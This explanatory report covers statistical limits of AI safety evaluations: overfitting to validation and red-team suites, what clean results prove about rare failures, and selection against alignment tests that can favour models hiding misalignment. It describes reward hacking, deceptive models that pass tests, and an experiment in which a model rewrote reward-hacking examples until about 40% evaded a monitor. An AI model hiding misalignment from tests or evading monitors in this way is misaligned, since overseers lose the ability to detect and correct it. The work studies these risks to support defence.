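Bertran and colleagues discuss several explanations for why the 2019 studies found little overfitting. Competing models often make similar predictions, and a test set with many possible answers is harder to exploit. Successful methods may also be simple enough to describe in a few words, in which case they can't contain much information about individual test items. Bertran and colleagues tested this last explanation with the same research agents they used to study one-bit feedback.

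1. An agent improved a model over many rounds, using exact validation scores.
2. A second agent summarised the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. A new agent received only this summary, the training data and basic instructions, and trained a model from them. It had no access to the validation data, the first agent's code or the record of its work.
4. The researchers compared the two models on the validation data.

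They did this for every checkpoint that had set a new record, and counted a checkpoint as reproduced if the new model came within 5% of its score. In a separate stress test, they made overfitting easy by letting agents see the validation data, telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs, and making some of the validation sets smaller.

| Data set | Task | Validation items, main / stress test | Reproduced from 32 tokens |
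|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predicting income from census data | 50,000 / 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene-Expr | Classifying synthetic gene data | 20,000 / 1,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Recognising sentiment in text | 20,000 / 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifying images, 10 classes | 5,000 / 200 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet-1K | Classifying images, 1,000 classes | 25,000 / 500 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Generating images | 5,000 / 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
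| HH-RLHF | Predicting which answer people prefer | 5,000 / 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Language modelling | 5 million tokens in both | 5 of 5 |

In the main experiment, the new agents reproduced 38 of 41 checkpoints. The summaries mattered, because agents given an empty one reached only about the level of the first agent's first checkpoint.

The formal guarantee is weak for a suite of ordinary size. If we count every possible 32-token summary with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the margin is 6.2 points for a suite of 50,000 items and 44 points for a suite of 1,000. The guarantee also covers only the rebuilt model, not the original.

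In the stress test, the agents usually discovered that they could train on the validation data. Of 102 checkpoints, 38 overfitted, which the researchers defined as scoring more than 10% better on validation data than on held-out data. New agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of the 38, a sensitivity of 100%. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so the specificity was 91%.

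Those figures come from a setting where more than a third of the checkpoints had overfitted, most of them blatantly. If only 5% of a developer's checkpoints had overfitted and the same error rates applied, about two thirds of the alarms would be false. An alarm would then justify testing the checkpoint on unopened prompts, but not discarding it.

The thresholds are also too coarse for low failure rates. A checkpoint that passes 98% of the reused prompts and 90% of new ones has a relative gap of 8.9%, so it would not count as overfitted, even though its failure rate is five times as high on the new prompts. A developer would have to define the gap in terms of failures and use enough prompts to measure it. The check also requires retraining the checkpoint on data without suite prompts, so it is practical mainly for short fine-tuning stages.

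### From ordinary benchmarks to adversarial suites

The reassuring evidence applies best when the prompts stay hidden and the developer sees only scores. Kaggle competitors and research agents worked under similar conditions and overfitted little, even after adapting to many results. This suggests that normal development usually causes far less error than the 41-point margin for exact scores, though it does not rule out rarer cases. Bertran and colleagues also cite a large reanalysis of automated tuning, which found that overfitting to validation scores was common and usually mild, but sometimes led to a worse choice than the default settings.

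The evidence carries over less well when the developer trains on the suite's prompts, as is routine in adversarial training. The agents in the stress test overfitted once they had the same kind of access. They had been told to win at all costs, so the rate of 38 in 102 doesn't predict what would happen in ordinary safety training. Still, a safety suite is in one respect easier to exploit than a benchmark with hidden answers, because the desired response to most of its prompts is some form of refusal. A model can improve its score by refusing anything that resembles those prompts, so a check for overfitting also needs to include harmless requests.

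Suite size also matters. The main experiments with agents used at least 5,000 validation items, while many adversarial suites have a few hundred. Small errors are also more serious at low failure rates. A difference of 1.9 points, the largest in the one-bit experiments, hardly matters for a classifier with 94% accuracy, but it could mean that a measured failure rate of 2% has a true value of nearly 4%.

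Evidence from fixed benchmarks doesn't cover prompt dependence, because nobody chose the images in ImageNet's new test set to defeat the latest classifier. The results from CART and GPT-Red are more relevant here than the Kaggle competitions, and they make rerunning the attack the most important check before a release. If the developer trained on the suite, the comparison with unopened prompts is the next most important.

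### When a check fails

A developer who runs all five comparisons can require significance at the 1% level for each, to keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. An overfitted checkpoint can still pass the check, because with 1,000 reused and 1,000 unopened prompts and a failure rate near 8%, a difference of less than about 2.4 percentage points would not be significant even at the 5% level.

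After a failed check, the developer may also want to try the next-best checkpoint on the same unopened prompts. This is safe if the developer ranks the candidates beforehand, sets a pass mark, and stops at the first candidate that passes. The finite-list bound then applies, as it does when a developer replaces a hidden set at the first pass. With five candidates and 1,000 unopened prompts, the margin is 5.1 points for whichever candidate passes. A checkpoint trained in response to the failures needs fresh prompts.

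## What a valid bound on the failure rate does not show

If a checkpoint that the developer chose in advance passes all 1,000 hidden prompts, its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If users send a million similar prompts a day, that could still mean about 3,000 failures a day. For severe harms the developer needs a far lower rate, and passing every prompt in a suite of ordinary size provides little evidence of a rate that low.

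### How much a clean result can shift belief

Kaur's preprint on red-team evaluations, mentioned earlier for its analysis of failed attacks, also calculates what a clean result is worth. The method compares how probable the result is under two possible failure rates, $p$ and half of $p$. For $n$ independent prompts without a failure, the odds shift towards the lower rate by the factor

$$B = \left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^n, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad n \approx \frac{2\ln B}{p}.$$

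It takes 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold from a failure rate $p$ of 1% towards half that rate. A developer who started with even odds between 1% and 0.5% would then put a probability of 91% on the lower rate. The required number of prompts rises roughly tenfold with each tenfold drop in $p$, to 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. With 100,000 clean prompts, even a twofold shift is possible only if $p$ is above about 1.4 in 100,000.

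The table applies the formula to 1,000 prompts and adds the case of a single failure.

| Rates compared | No failures in 1,000 | One failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 154 times towards the lower rate | 77 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.65 times towards the lower rate | 1.21 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.05 times towards the lower rate | 1.90 times towards the higher rate |

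In the first row, the developer would expect ten failures at the higher rate and five at the lower one, so even a single failure favours the lower rate. In the last row, finding no failures barely changes the odds of the higher rate, while finding one nearly doubles them. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common harms, but that for very rare ones developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

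The shift in the odds that a regulator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1%, but 92,097 at 0.01%. The largest of the eight suites Kaur audited has 2,100 items.

These figures assume approximately independent prompts, so a clean result on a suite built from a few templates is weaker evidence of a low failure rate. They also apply to a single checkpoint, whereas one selected as the best of 50 may have a clean result because of luck (the winner's curse). Kaur is the sole author of the preprint and assumes the failure rates instead of measuring them, but the mathematics is elementary and easy to check.

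When adding prompts cannot help, it can help to use a more sensitive judge that also counts partial or borderline harmful answers as failures. Failures then become more common, so finding none is more informative. But this evidence is about the broader category of answers, so the developer still needs an argument that connects it to the severe harm.

Even with a very large suite, the bound applies only to the distribution the suite was drawn from, and the future failure rate can be much higher. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the prompts in the collections were more than three times as similar to each other as to the user queries. Most of those queries were ordinary requests, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the collections resemble real attacks.

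### Attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones

The same calculation applies to an attack procedure, using its success rates on dangerous and acceptable models instead of the two failure rates. A failed attempt can therefore be uninformative even if the procedure has a high success rate.

Suppose one attack breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. An attempt then has a 10% chance of failing on a dangerous model and a 15% chance on an acceptable one, so a failure shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of 1.5. A second attack breaks 50% of dangerous models and 5% of acceptable ones, so its failure shifts the odds by $0.95/0.50 = 1.9$. After five independent failures, the factors are 7.6 and 25, so the attack with the lower success rate provides much stronger evidence that the model is acceptable.

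A good attack can also replace many prompts. In Kaur's earlier example, one failed attempt produced a ninefold shift. A developer trying to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same shift.

As with the stateless attacks described earlier, an attempt here is a whole campaign, however many prompts it contains, and each repetition has to start afresh. To find the success rates, the developer needs to run the attack on reference models known to be dangerous and on others known to be acceptable. Kaur notes that developers often build dangerous reference models but almost never report how often the attack succeeds on them. Acceptable ones are harder to find, because the developer must already know that they are safe. If the checkpoint can recognise a test and behaves better during it, the success rate on the reference models will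 overstate how well the attack works on the checkpoint.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Kaur's limits apply to counting failures in independent trials. Other methods deliberately make failures more common, then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this for the random variation in a model's answers to a fixed prompt.

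Random variation in a model's answers can greatly change the share of requests it answers harmfully. On 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose the most probable next token. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

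Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They then sample $k$ answers $y_i$ from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's probability of a harmful answer to prompt $x$ as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i \mid x)}\, h(x,y_i).$$

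If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, and 500 samples are enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The method requires access to the weights, which a developer testing its own checkpoints has. A more serious limitation is that each estimate applies to a single prompt. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but an ordinary paraphrase raised it to 19%. The developer still needs a representative sample of prompts to draw conclusions about a release.

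Angell and colleagues also used estimates from some prompts to accurately predict the highest risk among other prompts. But they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so paraphrases of the same request probably appeared on both sides of the split.

The smallest estimates are also hard to verify. The researchers checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to confirm a probability of one in a million. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful margin here because a single answer can have a very large weight.

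*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and reports that an existing type of estimate can be too high for rare events because of the internal structure of language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often twelve models consume extreme amounts of computing resources under a reference distribution of prompts. These methods can estimate rates too low for a passive benchmark to measure, but they too depend on a chosen distribution.

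### When the test stands in for alignment

So far the developer has wanted to know how often a checkpoint does something a judge can recognise. Sometimes the developer mainly wants to know whether the checkpoint is aligned, meaning that it has the goals the developer intended and does not merely behave well when tested. Nobody can observe this directly, so developers use tests that aligned models are more likely to pass than misaligned ones.

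Suppose 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model. A test gives the right answer 90% of the time for both kinds, so 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 models are aligned and 90 of them pass. The other 900 are misaligned and 90 of those pass too. A model that passes is therefore aligned with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \cdot 0.1}{0.9 \cdot 0.1 + 0.1 \cdot 0.9} = 50\%.$$

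More prompts of the same kind would not help if the misaligned models pass because the test misses their particular problem. Even if the developer knew every model's exact failure rate on the test, half of the models that pass would still be misaligned.

### Selecting on a test or training against it

The example comes from a forum post that argues for keeping such a test out of training. A developer can use the test in two ways. One is to train a model without the test, run the test at the end, and, if the model fails, discard it and try again with another randomly chosen training idea. Testing does not change the models, so the calculation above applies and the first model to pass is aligned with probability 50%. Because 18% of models pass, this takes between five and six attempts on average.

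The developer could instead add a penalty to the training objective whenever the model fails the test. If a small change to the weights can make a failing model pass without affecting its alignment, training will tend to make that change, because it is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. All 1,000 models then pass, but only 100 are aligned, so the probability that a passing model is aligned is back at 10%. The post describes this second result as a plausible guess about training, whereas the first follows from the assumptions.

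Real tests may be much worse, and aligned models much rarer. If only 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. The post accepts this. It aims to show that a developer who detects misalignment has an option besides stopping development or training against the detector, and that this option can be valuable without being sufficient. It adds that several decent tests together could be as good as one excellent test. Passing six independent tests this weak would raise the probability from 1% to 39%, but tests that miss the same misaligned models would add much less.

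*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a direct reply, objects that training on a test can also make alignment itself more likely. Its formula covers any method of training:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

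Training on the test usually reduces the first factor on the right, but it can increase the second. If this training made every model pass and also raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by selection alone. This could happen if a model is easy to influence early in training, before it can pass the test by deception, and keeps the values it acquires then. A developer who can make only one attempt may also prefer to train on the test, since selection requires more than one candidate.

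The reply does not claim that training on a test is generally better. It gives the example of a test that rewards models for admitting few mistakes, where training could do harm by favouring models that conceal them. Its formula shows how the two effects combine, but not how large either is for a real model. Without evidence that training on a test improves alignment, the developer has a good reason to keep at least one test out of training.

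### What repeated failures reveal

The 50% figure assumes that each attempt independently has a known 10% chance of success. But the attempts come from the same team, using similar data and methods, and nobody knows the true chance. As the reply points out, each failure should therefore lower the developer's estimate of how often the methods work.

Suppose the share of the team's attempts that produce an aligned model is equally likely to be 19% or 1%, which averages to 10%. If the first model passes the test, it is aligned with probability 50%, as before. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the probability is only about 25%, because the failures suggest that the team's methods rarely work. The probability falls even though the test is just as accurate and nobody has adapted anything to it. A report that mentions only the model that passed therefore omits relevant evidence.

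Developers also learn from failed models and change the next training run accordingly. The forum post concedes that ordinary model selection works this way, but argues that it is much closer to random retrying than to training on the test. Overfitting was small in the evidence from Kaggle, which supports this argument for ordinary benchmarks. For alignment tests, a change to the training run may address the cause of the misalignment or only remove the signs that the test detects.

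The table shows four possible results of such changes, starting from the original example. Aligned models pass 90% of the time in every row.

| Effect of the changes | Aligned models | Misaligned models that pass | All models that pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| They remove only the signs | 10% | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| They remove causes and signs | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
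| They remove only causes | 40% | 10% | 42% | 86% |

The second and fourth rows have almost the same pass rate, so the developer would see similar progress in both cases, even though most of the passing models are misaligned in one and aligned in the other.

None of the earlier methods for adaptive testing can distinguish these rows. One-bit feedback keeps the measured failure rate close to the true failure rate on the test's distribution, and fresh prompts give an unbiased estimate of that rate. But a model that has learned to hide the signs will also hide them on fresh prompts from the same distribution. An attacker that adapts to each checkpoint makes the test harder to pass, but a developer who retrains until the attacker fails still selects for models that defeat that attacker.

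We may learn little about a model's values from its test score. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which each model is a collection of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but has a negative value. In every generation, models with higher scores are more likely to be copied. When score and value were unrelated, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% of the total at the start to 34.7% at the end. When the two matched perfectly, there were none. The models' average test scores were nearly the same in both cases.

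In more complex versions of the simulation, deception fell significantly without a loss of test performance only when Eicher combined random changes to the models, tests that adapted and evaluators that improved. The simulation contains no language models and represents beliefs as pairs of numbers. It shows what selection on an imperfect score can do, but not how strong the effect is in real training.

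### Using several tests and holding some back

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay that gives its author's personal opinions, proposes a development process based on repeated testing. The developer audits a model at several points in training using many methods, including examining its internal activations and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If there is a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains again. The developer continues to monitor the model after release.

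The essay's central hypothesis is that this process will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds and that the resulting model is then very likely to be aligned. It also discusses the danger that each round selects for models that evade the tests. It says that thousands of rounds could plausibly do little damage with a full set of excellent and varied methods, but that a handful could cause a failure with only two or three methods. These are judgements, not measurements, and the essay says that the severity also depends on how likely misalignment was in the first place.

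The case for the proposal is that ignoring a warning sign would waste the best chance to correct the model. Finding the real cause corresponds to the last row of the table. The proposal's weakness is that the developer cannot directly check whether a change removed the cause or only the signs, so the process depends heavily on an accurate diagnosis.

In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how it tries to manage this. It does not train against its audits or its monitoring of training and deployment, or use them to tune corrections. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple separate test that reproduces it and develop a correction against that test, using training data from a third source. For subtle problems, the company says it makes changes only once it is confident that it understands the cause, and it has deliberately left some unwanted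 behaviour, such as whistleblowing, uncorrected because it lacked that understanding.

This is more careful than retraining until the audit passes, but information from the outer layer still reaches training, because the layer's findings determine which problems staff work on. The separation can also fail by accident. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the code that assigned rewards access to the model's written reasoning. Anthropic judges the overall risk of overfitting to its alignment tests to be low, but gives no numerical estimate.

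An experiment in the same report shows that a monitor can become less reliable when a model tries to evade it. The researchers asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting a flaw in the task, so that a monitor would miss them. After a single rewrite, the monitor still rated every example a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the examples fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test harsher than its real training, which does not use the monitor's output as a target. The result is still a reason to limit how much detail from a final audit reaches the people who design the next training run.

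*Putting up Bumpers* suggests in a note that developers should add new tests late in the process as the number of rounds grows. With the earlier figures, if changes have removed only the signs of misalignment, a passing model is aligned with probability 20%. Passing a new test that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the old test's, would raise that probability to 69%. If the new test looks for the same signs as the old one, the gain could be close to zero. The full gain is also available only the first time the test is used, because retraining in response to its results starts the same selection again.
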